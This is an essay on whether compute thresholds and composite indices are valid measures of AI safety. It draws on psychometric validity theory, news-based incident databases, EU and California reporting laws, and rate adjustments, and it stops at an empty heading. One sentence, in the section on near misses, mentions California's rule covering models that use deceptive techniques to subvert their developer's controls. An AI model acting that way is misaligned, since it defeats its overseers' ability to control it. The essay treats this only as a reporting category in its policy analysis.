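# The validity of compute thresholds and composite indices as measures of AI safety outcomes

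## Composite indices, compute thresholds and validity

Governments, research institutes and campaign groups use composite indices and compute thresholds when they discuss the safety of artificial intelligence (AI), meaning the prevention of harm from AI systems. A composite index places countries or companies on a single scale, and a compute threshold picks out AI models by the amount of calculation used to make them. Neither is a count of accidents, crimes or injuries, so treating either as a measure of safety requires an inference, which may or may not be sound. Psychologists and statisticians have worked for some seventy years on how to judge such inferences, mostly for school tests and personality questionnaires. They call this work validation, and much of it applies to AI.

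### Composite indicators

A composite index, or composite indicator, is a single score produced by rescaling, weighting and combining several indicators. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) recommends composite indices for multidimensional concepts that no single indicator can capture, such as competitiveness or sustainability.

*Composite indices and preference-based measures of wellbeing*, a brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, uses two imaginary people to show how a composite index is calculated. Person A earns 50,000 euros and has a health score of 70 out of 100. Person B earns 40,000 euros and has a health score of 100. Euros and health points cannot be added directly, so the analyst first rescales each to run from 0 to 1. With 100,000 euros as the top of the income scale, A gets 0.5 for income and 0.7 for health, and B gets 0.4 and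 1.0. If the two components count equally, B ranks as better off, with an average of 0.7 to A's 0.6. A national index combines more components in the same way, and its makers also have to choose the components, scales and weights.

According to Puerta Pereira's *The State Of The Art of Existing AI Indexes*, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) builds its AI Preparedness Index from 28 indicators for each of 174 countries. It sorts the indicators into four groups (digital infrastructure, human capital and labour policy, innovation and economic integration, regulation and ethics), rescales and averages them within each group, and then averages the four results to give a score between 0 and 1. The indicators include broadband subscriptions, postal reliability, the share of graduates in science and engineering, the mean tariff rate and government effectiveness. Puerta Pereira notes that many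 of these are broad indicators with no specific link to AI, and that several record people's perceptions. None of them is a count of harm from AI, which is not a defect in an index of readiness to adopt a technology, but it does mean that a high score does not show that a country is safe.

### Compute thresholds

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication. For example, if a hypothetical developer trains a model on 10,000 chips that each complete 10^15 operations per second, the chips together perform 10^19 operations per second and reach 10^26 FLOP after 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days.

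A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a model or its developer takes on extra legal duties. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which his successor revoked in 2025, set one at 10^26 operations. Developers of models above it had to report the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave).

A compute threshold rests on a single resource figure, so it is not a composite in the statistical sense. It raises the same question as an index because both are proxies, meaning measurable quantities that people use in place of ones they cannot measure directly. The OECD handbook gives the example of a statistician who cannot find out how many employees use computers and may instead count those who have access to one. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, similarly describes the aim of a threshold in AI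 policy as choosing a quantity that can proxy for the riskiest models.

Bommasani finds that researchers disagree on whether compute thresholds work well. Some think they are desirable if legislators implement them carefully. Others, including Sara Hooker, would avoid them as poor proxies for risk. A third group, which includes Bommasani in his earlier work, would not use compute alone but might combine it with measures closer to the risk. Part of the difficulty is that regulators can measure training compute reliably, but it may track risk poorly, while statistics on how people use a released model may track risk well but are hard to collect, a trade-off Bommasani describes.

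Legislators have begun to hedge by combining compute with a developer's revenue, a model's reach or its test results. A legal test that joins two or more measures with "and" or "or" is a composite trigger. Unlike a composite indicator that averages its components, an "and" test does not let a high value on one measure make up for a low value on another. A company that uses enormous compute but has revenue just below the threshold is therefore not covered by the law.

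### The results chain

People who evaluate public programmes describe how they expect spending to produce results as a chain of input, activity, output and outcome. The same chain helps show how far a given number is from measuring safety itself. For an AI safety institute, a public body that tests advanced models for dangerous behaviour, the inputs are its budget, staff and computers, and the activity is testing. Its reports are outputs, the things an organisation directly produces. Laws and scientific papers are outputs too. The outcome is the change in the world that the inputs, activities and outputs are meant to bring about, which here is less harm or less risk of harm from AI.

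Each step between funding a safety institute and preventing harm can fail. Suppose an institute spends 50 million dollars in a year, runs 40 tests and issues 12 reports. The money might have bought fewer tests if developers had refused access to their models. A report prevents nothing if the developer ignores it or would have found and fixed the fault without it. The three figures measure only the institute's activity. Harm avoided is harder to establish because it requires comparing that year with the same year without the institute, which nobody can observe.

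Outcomes also depend on background conditions, such as national income or the number of users, that lie outside the chain and are not part of the safety effort. If harmful incidents in the constructed country rise from 100 to 120 in a year when the number of users doubles, incidents per user fall by 40 per cent, even though the raw count would make the institute look like a failure. A confounder is a factor that influences both a score and an outcome, and so distorts the relation between them. National wealth is a likely confounder, since a rich country can afford a large institute and probably also has more people using AI.

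According to the OECD handbook, composite indices too often combine measures of inputs and outputs. Its example is an innovation index that adds research spending to the number of new products. An index meant to measure a country's innovation performance should include only the products, or the products per unit of spending. By the same reasoning, if an AI safety index added an institute's budget to a measure of harm, a larger budget would improve the score whether or not the spending reduced harm.

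Training compute is also an input, used to build a model. It affects what the model can do, which in turn affects what people do with it and what harm follows. Readers take a large safety budget as a good sign and a large training run as a warning, and in both cases they infer the outcome from the input without considering the steps in between.

### Kinds of validity

Whether such a leap is sound depends on evidence, and the terms for classifying that evidence come largely from *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955). Content validity is the degree to which a test's items fairly sample the whole field that interests the tester. A set of tests for dangerous AI capabilities that covered hacking but not biology would have poor content validity. Predictive validity is the degree to which a score forecasts the outcome its users care about. Cronbach and Meehl mention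 a questionnaire on vocational interests: students who scored high on engineering interests in college were mostly in engineering careers 19 years later. They also observe that an employer who has no interest in whether a worker can manipulate blocks may still use a block test because it predicts something the employer does care about. Similarly, regulators have no interest in the number of calculations used to train a model, but may use it to predict something they do care about.

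Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the concept it is said to measure. It matters when the concept has no accepted measure, as with anxiety and, for the most part, safety. In an invented example from Cronbach and Meehl, a test correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. This correlation is enough to show that the test predicts sweating. But if the tester claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, a critic can reply that it might measure academic ambition, and more evidence is needed. The test also correlates with friends' ratings of the students' tenseness and with loss of mental efficiency under electric shock, but not with social class or vocational aim. Each result makes one interpretation more plausible and another less so, and the case for the construct rests on the accumulated evidence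 rather than on a single coefficient.

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, divide this kind of evidence into convergent validity, which is agreement between independent ways of measuring the same thing, and discriminant validity, which is the absence of too much agreement with measures of other things. Their classic example of failure is a test of "social intelligence" that Robert L. Thorndike examined in 1936. Three of its subtests correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31, generally less than they correlated with subtests of ordinary mental alertness, so there was little sign that the test measured a separate ability.

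Both ideas apply to AI indices. The consultancy Oxford Insights publishes a Government AI Readiness Index, which might be expected to agree with the IMF's index. Agreement would be convergent evidence only to the extent that the two are independent, and according to the lists in Puerta Pereira, both include government effectiveness and internet access. Comparison with national income would provide discriminant evidence. If an index of AI safety rose and fell almost exactly with income per head, its makers would struggle to show that it measured anything beyond wealth. Under the OECD handbook, builders should check their indicators for this dependence.

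Campbell and Fiske also distinguish validity from reliability, which is agreement between two attempts to measure the same thing by methods as similar as possible. Two auditors who get the same FLOP count from the same logs have shown that the count is reliable, but not that it is a valid measure of danger.

### Validity belongs to a use

Cronbach and Meehl thought it naive to ask simply whether a metric is valid: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." The psychologist Samuel Messick developed this into a general doctrine in 1989. He restated it in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), describing validity as an overall judgement of how well evidence and theory support the interpretations people put on scores and the actions they base on them. He defined "score" broadly enough to cover institutions and social indicators such as a school dropout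 rate, so the doctrine applies without modification to a national index or a FLOP count.

The evidence needed to justify a compute threshold depends on how officials use it. A regulator may use a threshold of 10^26 FLOP as a screen, a quick first test that selects models for closer examination. This use assumes only that most of the models worth examining lie above the threshold. An official who cites the same figure as proof that a particular model is dangerous claims far more. Treating every model below the threshold as harmless is a different claim, which a single small but dangerous model would refute.

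*Validity*, the first chapter of the 2014 *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, makes a test's developer responsible for providing evidence for the uses the developer intends, and makes anyone who proposes a new use responsible for providing evidence for that use. Under this rule, the IMF must defend its index as a measure of preparedness, and a campaign group that quotes the index as a ranking of safety must provide its own evidence for that use.

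Messick names two ways an interpretation of a score can go wrong. The score may leave out important parts of the concept, which he calls construct underrepresentation, or it may reflect things outside the concept, which he calls construct-irrelevant variance. The preparedness index has both faults if someone reads it as a safety index, because it omits harm and includes tariffs. Messick also treats the consequences of using a score as evidence about its validity, but bad effects count against validity only when they stem from one of these two faults. He considers unwelcome effects of an accurate score a problem of social policy.

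Messick and the 2014 *Standards* treat validity as a single judgement based on several kinds of evidence, including content and prediction. The older names are still convenient for distinguishing these kinds of evidence, but the unified view rules out relying on only one. *Validity* gives the example of an employment test that predicts job performance well. This is ordinarily not enough to justify using the test, because someone must still ask whether the measure of job performance was good.

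### Measuring a thing and defining it

All these checks assume that there is something for the score to be right or wrong about. Temperature is a clear example. Cronbach and Meehl recall that people first judged hotness by touch, and that they came to trust the mercury thermometer because its readings roughly agreed with touch, different observers read it alike, and samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading. Physicists later explained why mercury expands with heat. By then, people could use the thermometer to correct judgments made by touch, which makes sense only if heat exists independently of both.

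Many composite indices do not measure a quantity that exists independently of their indicators. IMF staff, for example, choose the components of AI preparedness and average them, so preparedness in that sense is defined by the average. Removing tariffs from the list would slightly change the concept itself. Statisticians call a model reflective when the indicators are effects of an underlying quantity, as a high thermometer reading is an effect of body heat, and formative when the indicators make up the quantity. Mazziotta (2024), of the Italian Institute of Statistics, includes this contrast in a webinar on composite indices. The OECD handbook refers to "effect and cause indicators" but leaves their relation to its methods for a future edition.

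The two models require different tests. If an index measures an independent quantity, its components should tend to move together, other instruments should agree with it, and predictions from it should come true. If the index defines its subject, its components need not correlate at all. A country may have fast broadband and weak laws, and the index should count both. This kind of index should be judged by whether its list of components is complete for its purpose, whether there is a reason to include each one, and whether the data and arithmetic are sound. The OECD handbook likewise bases the justification for a composite on its fitness for purpose and acceptance by peers.

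It is a mistake to quote a defining index as though it were a measurement. A country may score 0.7 for preparedness by the rules of the index, but showing that it is therefore less likely to suffer serious harm from AI requires data on harm, however carefully the index was constructed. Composite triggers can be misread in the same way. When a legislature applies a label such as "large developer" to every company above set levels of compute and revenue, it defines a class. Nobody can prove that definition false, but the legislature can be wrong about whether the dangerous models come mainly from companies in that class.

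## Defining the safety outcome and counting it

Anyone checking a score against harm must first decide which harm to count. AI safety may mean fewer deaths, less fraud, fewer wrongful arrests or a lower chance of a disaster that kills millions, and a country can do well on one of these and badly on another. Validation therefore begins with a written definition of the outcome, precise enough that two people working separately would count the same events.

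*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) adapts a template from clinical medicine. The analyst names the subject at risk, the opportunity for harm (whatever exposes the subject to it), the risk event to count and the timeframe. In its worked example, the subjects are conversations between US users and chatbots, and the opportunity arises when a user seeks support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The risk event is a chatbot encouraging self-harm or failing to discourage it, and the timeframe is a calendar year.

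The answer depends heavily on these choices. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that about 4 million conversations met the description in 2025. When they searched two databases of news reports for the same year, they found six cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts in one and three in the other. Restricting the subject to teenagers would shift attention from general chatbots to companion apps, which have fewer users but are popular with the young. The analyst must also choose between gross and net harm. Suppose a fleet of driverless taxis injures 10 people on routes where human drivers would have injured 30. The gross harm is 10 injuries, but the net effect is 20 fewer injuries.

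The safety outcome can also be defined as either harm that has occurred or the probability of future harm. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm, and an AI hazard as one that could plausibly lead to an incident. An analyst can test a readiness score from 2024 against injuries in 2025. But a low injury count does not show that a country has halved the probability of a catastrophe before 2040, because everyday accidents and catastrophes may have different causes.

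### Databases built from news reports

Most public data on AI harm comes from the press. Volunteers and editors compile the AI Incident Database by collecting news reports and merging those about the same event into one numbered incident. Atherton (2026), one of the editors, reports in *AI Incident Roundup* that the numbering had reached 1618 by the end of July 2026, with 148 additions from May to July, 109 in the previous three months, and 108 in the three months before that.

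The 148 new entries from the summer of 2026 do not show that harm rose by a third. At least 15 of them concern Kosovo, because fake videos around an election there led Atherton to search back through the local press. Others describe much older events, such as a Maryland arrest in 2021. Editors also add entries to past years, so a total for 2023 depends on when the analyst downloads it, as Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* warns.

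The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* relies on software instead of editors. A commercial service, Event Registry, processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those that cover the same event. Language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. In early December 2026 the monitor listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards. Nine of the 17 newest entries were hazards, including a warning by Elon Musk that AI could cause human extinction. A total that includes such entries rises when public figures talk more about danger, even if nobody is harmed.

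Both collections miss events that journalists do not cover, and these gaps are systematic. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that journalists prefer surprising or controversial stories and that the database relies almost exclusively on English-language reports. Journalists will cover a robotaxi in a flooded road but rarely the gradual erosion of privacy. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of what companies disclose to investors, adds that incident databases over-represent large AI companies from English-speaking countries. Differences in raw counts between countries would therefore partly reflect differences in press coverage.

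### Reports required by law

Mandatory company reports to public authorities could fill some of these gaps, because developers know things that journalists don't. According to *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), a developer's serious-incident report under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers the dates, the victim or harm, the chain of events, the model and the root cause.

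The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties. Article 73 applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk, and its deadlines depend on the harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) gives them as 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days otherwise. Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report to the European AI Office "without undue delay", but *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that the article sets no fixed period.

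California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires developers of the most advanced AI models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition is narrow enough that the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) counts only once it has led to harm such as death or injury.

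Small changes in such definitions can greatly change a count. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act, a similar law, tied safety incidents to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. An accident that killed 50 people and did little other damage would not have counted. The final version uses California's definition, which sets no such minimum for some kinds of incident, so a theft of model weights that leads to a single death counts.

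Neither the EU nor California yet publishes a running count to compare with those of the news databases. Mengesha and colleagues point out that EU authorities have no mandate to combine or publish the reports they receive, and that SB 53 does not require public disclosure. Many other countries do not require reporting at all. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* compiled 105 records on serious-incident reporting, of which 27 describe a rule or recommendation and 78 confirm that none exists. Even a published total of zero would be ambiguous, since it might mean that nothing had happened, that events fell outside the definition or that companies had not complied.

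### Explaining a rise from 366 to 7,979

The *Global Index for AI Safety* (2025), which ranks 40 countries by readiness, tabulates yearly totals from the OECD monitor that show how easily a count can mislead. The total was 441 in 2019 and 366 in 2022, then rose to 3,902 in 2023 and 7,979 in 2024, even though the 2024 count runs only to October. The 2024 figure is 21.8 times that of 2022, and the *Global Index* concludes that the global AI safety environment is becoming more severe.

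A recorded total of this kind is roughly the product of four quantities:

recorded incidents ≈ amount of use × harm per use × share of harm that the press reports × share of reports that the classifier accepts

Only the second factor shows whether the systems have become more dangerous to use. If each of the four factors had grown about 2.16-fold, their product would have grown 21.8-fold. The same increase could also have occurred while harm per use fell.

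AI use has grown since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Mengesha and colleagues cite figures of 140 million weekly ChatGPT users in January 2024 and 300 million a year later. The incident count also roughly doubled between 2023 and 2024. But the monitor covers many other systems, including cars and facial recognition, and nobody has a total for the use of all of them.

Press coverage of AI also grew. The OECD notes on the monitor's page that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, which suggests that much of the rise in recorded incidents reflects more reporting on AI in general. This share doesn't measure the rate of harm, because more stories about new products would lower it even if the amount of harm stayed the same.

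Classification can also distort the count, though less obviously. The tabulated figures come from an older classifier. The OECD's *Event Registry data* reports its precision as 89 per cent, meaning that 89 per cent of the items it labelled as incidents were incidents. The test set contained 245 incidents and 94 other items, but only about one in 100 of the AI-related events that the monitor now processes each day is classified as an incident or hazard. Suppose a classifier finds 9 of every 10 real incidents and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everything else. Among 1,000 events with 10 real incidents, it would flag 9 of the real ones and about 10 false ones. The number of false alarms would grow with the volume of AI news even if harm stayed constant.

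In November 2024 the OECD replaced this classifier with language models and began to relabel older entries. The tabulation ends before this change, so the change cannot explain the rise, but it makes later totals hard to compare with earlier ones. The tabulated years add up to 13,469 incidents. The OECD listed 19,565 in December 2026, which leaves about 6,100 for the 25 months after the tabulation, or 8 a day, compared with about 26 a day in 2024. It is more likely that the new method counts fewer events, or that relabelling has removed many old ones, than that reported harm has fallen by two-thirds.

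The AI Incident Database shows a much smaller rise. Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, reports growth of 50 per cent a year from 2022 to 2024, or a factor of 2.25 over two years. Both instruments draw on the news, but their growth factors differ almost tenfold. Part of the gap may arise because human editors can process only so many reports. The smaller figure also has two opposing biases, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI agents. Public attention brings in more reports, but as AI becomes routine, individual failures attract less coverage. The paper's guess is that under-reporting is much the larger effect.

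Harm per use may still have risen. The sources do not show how much each cause contributed to the factor of 21.8, so that figure should not be presented as a measure of growing danger.

### Comparing news counts with better records

Incident counts for self-driving cars can be checked independently, because California requires companies that test these cars on public roads to report every collision within ten days and to declare the miles driven. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, compared the state's monthly collision totals with the AI Incident Database. The correlation was 0.123, and allowing for reporting delays raised it to only 0.199. The database had no incidents in more than half of the months, although the state recorded at least one collision every month.

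They then used each source to sort the months into phases, such as "rapid expansion", and found that the two sources agreed in 15.3 per cent of months, compared with the 9.7 per cent expected by chance. The comparison is somewhat harsh, because the database includes crashes outside California and the state records include minor bumps that no newspaper would mention. Even so, the news count was almost useless as a guide to collisions.

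Abraham and colleagues also used the mileage data to calculate incidents per million miles. Between late 2020 and late 2024, the raw news count was flat while the rate per mile fell, which they attribute to an increase in driving rather than an increase in danger. The decline was not statistically significant (p = 0.274), so a trend of that size could easily have arisen by chance.

Harm from chatbots is harder to count because no authority collects data equivalent to collisions and miles driven. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor for self-harm cases involving chatbots and found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. Duplicates are common partly because the monitor stops adding articles to an event after four days, so later articles may be recorded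 as new events.

The totals are estimates based on user numbers and figures published by OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Conversations in which a user sought this kind of support rose from about 4 million to 12 million, and those with a harmful or inadequate reply rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. Total harm by this definition grew by two-thirds, even though the share of these conversations with such a reply fell from 60 to 33 per cent.

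The estimated fall in harm per conversation depends almost entirely on OpenAI's own test results for successive models, which Mengesha and colleagues applied to every other company's chatbots. Users may have fared better, but the estimate provides no independent evidence that they did. After allowing for uncertainty in the inputs, the researchers' model gave a 58.6 per cent probability that exposure was rising while harm per conversation was falling, and a 31.6 per cent probability that the data were too weak to classify.

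### From counts to rates

Comparisons of incident counts between companies also need a denominator, such as the number of users. *Whose Risks Count?* links OpenAI to more incidents than any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet, Google's parent. Both have so many users that they could top such a list even if their products were safer than average.

Epidemiologists handle this with the observed-to-expected ratio. They calculate how many cases a group would have at a reference rate, then divide the actual number of cases by that figure. A ratio above 1 means more cases than expected. The following hypothetical example uses a reference rate of 2 incidents per million users, which might come from the whole market.

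| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 100 million | 10 million |
| Observed incidents | 150 | 40 |
| Expected incidents | 200 | 20 |
| Observed-to-expected ratio | 0.75 | 2.0 |

Firm A has almost four times as many incidents as firm B, so it ranks worse by raw count. But A has a quarter fewer incidents than expected, while B has twice as many as expected, so B ranks worse by the ratio of observed to expected incidents.

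An ordinary rate would have given the same ranking, at 1.5 incidents per million users for A and 4 for B. The ratio is more useful when users differ in vulnerability. Suppose the reference rate is 1 per million for adults and 6 per million for teenagers, and teenagers make up 6 million of B's 10 million users. B's expected count is then 4 + 36 = 40, and its ratio falls to 1.0. If A has 20 million teenagers, its expected count remains 200. Whether this adjustment is fair depends on the outcome the analyst has chosen. It is fair if the question is how well B protects the users it has, but it hides part of the harm if B deliberately built a product to attract teenagers.

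The choice of denominator can also reverse the result. B has more incidents per user than A, but if B's users each hold four times as many conversations, it has fewer incidents per conversation. Conversations may be a closer measure of the opportunity for harm, but users are easier to count.

No denominator corrects for unreported incidents. If journalists had missed two of every three incidents at A and none at B, A's true count would be 450 and its ratio 2.25, higher than B's. Journalists probably miss a larger share at B, since they pay more attention to large companies, but nobody knows how much larger. According to Booth, more than a third of the incidents recorded since 2023 also have no known developer. A news report on a deepfake scam, for example, may name the platform that carried it but not the tool that made it.

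The ratio is also less reliable when the expected count is small. A third firm with 500,000 users would have an expected count of 1, so two incidents would give it the same ratio as B. If incidents occur independently, this firm would have two or more by chance in about 26 per cent of years. B, with 20 expected, would almost never have 40 by chance.

### Catastrophes that have not happened

Every country and company has a count of zero AI catastrophes, defined here as events that kill thousands of people or more. An index cannot correlate with an outcome that never varies, so these counts cannot show whether high scorers are safer than low scorers.

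A run of zeros is also weak evidence that the probability is low. If the yearly probability of a catastrophe is constant and each year is independent, ten years without one rule out only yearly probabilities above about 26 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level, because 0.74 to the tenth power is about 0.05. Even this bound assumes that the systems of ten years ago were as dangerous as today's. Abraham and colleagues call the first phase in their scheme "No Evidenced Occurrence" and do not treat it as evidence that harm is absent.

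Analysts therefore have to use proxies, such as near misses, which are events that could have caused serious harm but did not. For example, a developer might discover an intruder before anyone has copied a dangerous model. Near misses occur more often than catastrophes and may reveal the same weaknesses. Some events, such as the 2026 incidents at AI companies, cause a small harm and are also a warning of a larger one.

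The reporting laws cover few near misses. According to *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026), both the EU Act and SB 53 require a report in most cases only after actual harm. The clearest exception is SB 53's provision on models that use deceptive techniques to subvert their developer's controls. A developer may see its model help someone with a biological weapon but have no way of knowing whether an attack followed. Some assessors of national policy now check whether near misses are covered, and *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) includes this among its criteria.

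Near misses would be hard to interpret even with better reporting. A company that watches its systems closely will find more of them than a careless one, so a rising count may mean better supervision. The analyst also needs to know how often a near miss becomes a catastrophe, which nobody can estimate directly when no catastrophe has occurred. Fifty near misses correspond to an expected 0.5 catastrophes if the proportion is 1 in 100, but to 0.005 if it is 1 in 10,000.

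A developer or safety institute can give every model the same dangerous tasks before release and compare the results, without waiting for an accident. These tests do not show how many people will actually attempt such tasks or whether other defences would stop them. A chatbot that does well in a short test may also do worse in a long conversation. Another problem is that incident data can include test results. Mengesha and colleagues matched 12 entries for 2025 in the AI Incident Database to their self-harm question, and three of those were reports of safety tests. An analyst who used such entries to check whether test results predict incidents would partly be comparing test results with other test results.

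Of these proxies, only probability forecasts address future catastrophe directly. Experts can consider evidence that no database contains, but their estimates may differ by a factor of a thousand. Mengesha and colleagues decline to give an estimate of harm when the plausible range spans more than two orders of magnitude. That rule would exclude a forecast of "between 0.01 and 10 per cent".

Forecasts of rare events are also slow to check. A common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Suppose the true yearly probability of a catastrophe is 10 per cent, and one forecaster says 10 per cent every year while another says 1 per cent. In each year without a catastrophe, the first scores 0.01 and the second 0.0001. There is a 59 per cent chance that five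 years will pass without a catastrophe, leaving the forecaster who was wrong with the better record. Forecasters can build a record more quickly on common events, such as thefts or minor accidents, but using it to judge their forecasts of catastrophes assumes that skill at predicting common events carries over to rare ones.

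## Sorting a metric's components into means, conditions and ends

After specifying which harm counts, an analyst can identify which components of a score measure it. Many composite indices add together things that may reduce harm, things that merely accompany it, and the harm itself. Researchers on human wellbeing have debated this practice since the 1970s, especially over the Human Development Index (HDI), and most of their arguments also apply to AI.

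### Veenhoven's four kinds of wellbeing

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has published the Human Development Index (HDI) since 1990. In its basic form, it combines buying power per person, education and life expectancy at birth into one score for each country. In *Subjective Measures of Well-being* (2004), the Dutch sociologist Ruut Veenhoven rejects it as a measure of overall wellbeing, arguing that its three components are different kinds of thing.

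Veenhoven distinguishes a person's chances of a good life from how their life turns out. He also distinguishes outer qualities, which belong to the surroundings or the wider world, from inner qualities, which belong to the person. Together these distinctions give four kinds of wellbeing, and each component of the HDI falls under one of them.

| | Outer | Inner |
|---|---|---|
| Chances | Living in a good environment (HDI: income) | Being able to cope with life (HDI: education) |
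| Results | Being of worth to the world (HDI: nothing) | Enjoying life (HDI: life expectancy) |

Income is a chance because people may or may not use it to live well. Education is also a chance, but one they carry with them. Only life expectancy is a result, and Veenhoven adds that a long life has value only if it remains satisfying. In a later chapter, *Quality of Life and Happiness*, Veenhoven notes that people can waste good chances through stupidity or bad luck, or make much of their lives despite poor ones.

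He calls adding chances to results adding apples and oranges, and compares it to measuring public health by adding the quality of a country's sewage system to the number of days its people are ill. No serious epidemiologist would do this, because the useful question is how the two are related. A government needs to know how good the sewers must be to prevent a given amount of illness, and it cannot work that out from the sum.

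He makes a related point about happiness questionnaires. Some include items on whether people have plans and goals, so their scores can't be used to find out whether having goals makes people happy. An AI safety index that gives points for safety institutes has the same flaw. A finding that countries with institutes score higher would only reflect how the index awards points.

Veenhoven also objects to adding outer and inner qualities, even though both may be chances, because what matters is how well a person's abilities fit the surroundings. Schooling, for example, is more useful in a modern city than in a traditional farming society. Similarly, a country whose companies build the most advanced AI models probably needs more expert supervision than one whose residents only use them.

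### Arguments in defence of the HDI

The UNDP's main defence of the components of its Human Development Index draws on the economist Amartya Sen, who proposed judging development by people's capabilities, or what they are able to do and be. *Composite Indices of Human Well-being* (McGillivray and Noorbakhsh, 2004) surveys the dispute over the components and quotes the UNDP's 1995 report, which lists the abilities to live a long and healthy life, to be knowledgeable and to have the resources for a decent standard of living. On this reading, income has no value of its own but stands in for food, shelter and other things that money buys and that the index does not measure separately.

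The UNDP's treatment of income fits this defence. Since 1999 the UNDP has used the logarithm of income, so a rise from $1,000 to $2,000 per head adds as much to the score as a rise from $10,000 to $20,000. A stand-in for capabilities should behave roughly like this, because extra money adds less to what people can do once they have the basics. But income is still a proxy, and how closely it follows capabilities in a particular country is an empirical question. The same defence could apply to an AI index that counts safety staff as a stand-in for the quality of supervision, which is hard to observe. It would require evidence that companies with more safety staff supervise their models better.

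Another argument for including means comes from Morris, who designed an earlier quality-of-life index and held that an index of ends alone has little relevance because governments design policies around means. A government can build clinics, for example, but it cannot directly control how long people live. Veenhoven answers that ends are better for judging whether a policy has worked. A government could serve both purposes by publishing the number of clinics and life expectancy separately, but a single score that adds them together serves neither.

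Defenders can also present the HDI as a stated value judgement. The 1990 report defined human development as enlarging people's choices, the most critical being a long and healthy life, education and a decent standard of living. For someone who accepts that definition, being able to read is part of a good life, whatever else it leads to. Veenhoven can call education a mere chance only because he thinks the result that counts is a long and enjoyable life. Data cannot settle this disagreement because it is about what to value.

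This is a respectable position, but it raises the question of what the list leaves out. One critic, Hopkins, observed that the HDI would be high for someone who spent a long life in prison with access to a library. The defence is also much weaker for AI safety, because hardly anyone values a safety institute, a patent or a signed declaration for its own sake, as plenty of people value education.

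A more practical argument for a single number is that it attracts public attention. Mahbub ul Haq, the Pakistani economist who launched the UNDP's reports, was at first unsure about using an index as crude as the HDI. Sen recalls in The Independent's *Obituary* of Haq, who died in 1998, that Haq came to think readers given a set of tables would go back to gross national product (GNP), a country's total income. Haq therefore wanted one number "of the same level of vulgarity as the GNP" that better reflected social conditions, and he hoped it would draw readers to the tables. Sen calls the HDI a very limited indicator and credits the reports mainly for their detailed statistics.

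Haq was right about the press. Democracy Uprising's *From Within the Labyrinth, A Call for Human Development* (2005) quotes Sen as saying that virtually every newspaper in the world covered the report, although newspapers rarely noticed UN reports. But this coverage doesn't show whether the HDI adds information. In a 1991 study, McGillivray found a correlation of 0.859 between the HDI and the logarithm of GNP per head across 119 countries, and concluded that for many groups of countries the index revealed little beyond what income already showed.

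McGillivray and Noorbakhsh accept that this redundancy matters much less if the aim is advocacy. People can use an index to persuade finance ministers to think about schools even if it ranks countries much as income does. But they warn that governments may try to raise their HDI at the expense of more urgent needs. This danger is greater for an index of AI policy, because a government can sign a declaration or found an institute far more quickly than it can lengthen its citizens' lives.

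### Counting only outcomes

The non-profit Social Progress Imperative follows a stricter rule in its Social Progress Index, which counts only outcomes, not inputs. For example, it measures a population's health but not government spending on healthcare. The index also excludes income, so researchers can compare it with national income to see what wealth contributes. They cannot properly do this with the HDI because it already includes income.

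Veenhoven's example of what can go wrong without such a rule is spending on social security. Several indices of living conditions include it, yet he reports that people in high-spending nations thrive no better than people in otherwise comparable nations that spend modestly.

Veenhoven's preferred measure, happy life years, consists entirely of results. He multiplies life expectancy by average life satisfaction on a ten-point scale and divides by ten. For the United States in 1995, a life expectancy of 76.4 years and a satisfaction of 7.4 give about 56.5 happy life years (the paper prints 56.9, apparently a slip). He sees no need to add income or schooling, because if people live long and happily, their surroundings and abilities must have been good enough.

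An outcome measure is still a poor guide to who deserves credit. Veenhoven reports that economic development, political freedom, the rule of law and similar features of a society explain about 75 per cent of the differences in happy life years between countries. Most of these change slowly, so a new government inherits most of its score. The problem could be worse in AI safety, where a country with no policy might rank as the safest because hardly anyone there used AI. Analysts therefore still need data on background conditions, but they should use the data to estimate how much harm to expect, as with the observed-to-expected ratio, and should not award points for the conditions themselves.

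The rule also fails for catastrophes, because every country's count is still zero. This is the best argument for including means in an AI safety index, and it justifies collecting information about them. Whoever publishes the index must then say which components are means and why they should be expected to work.

### A test for each component

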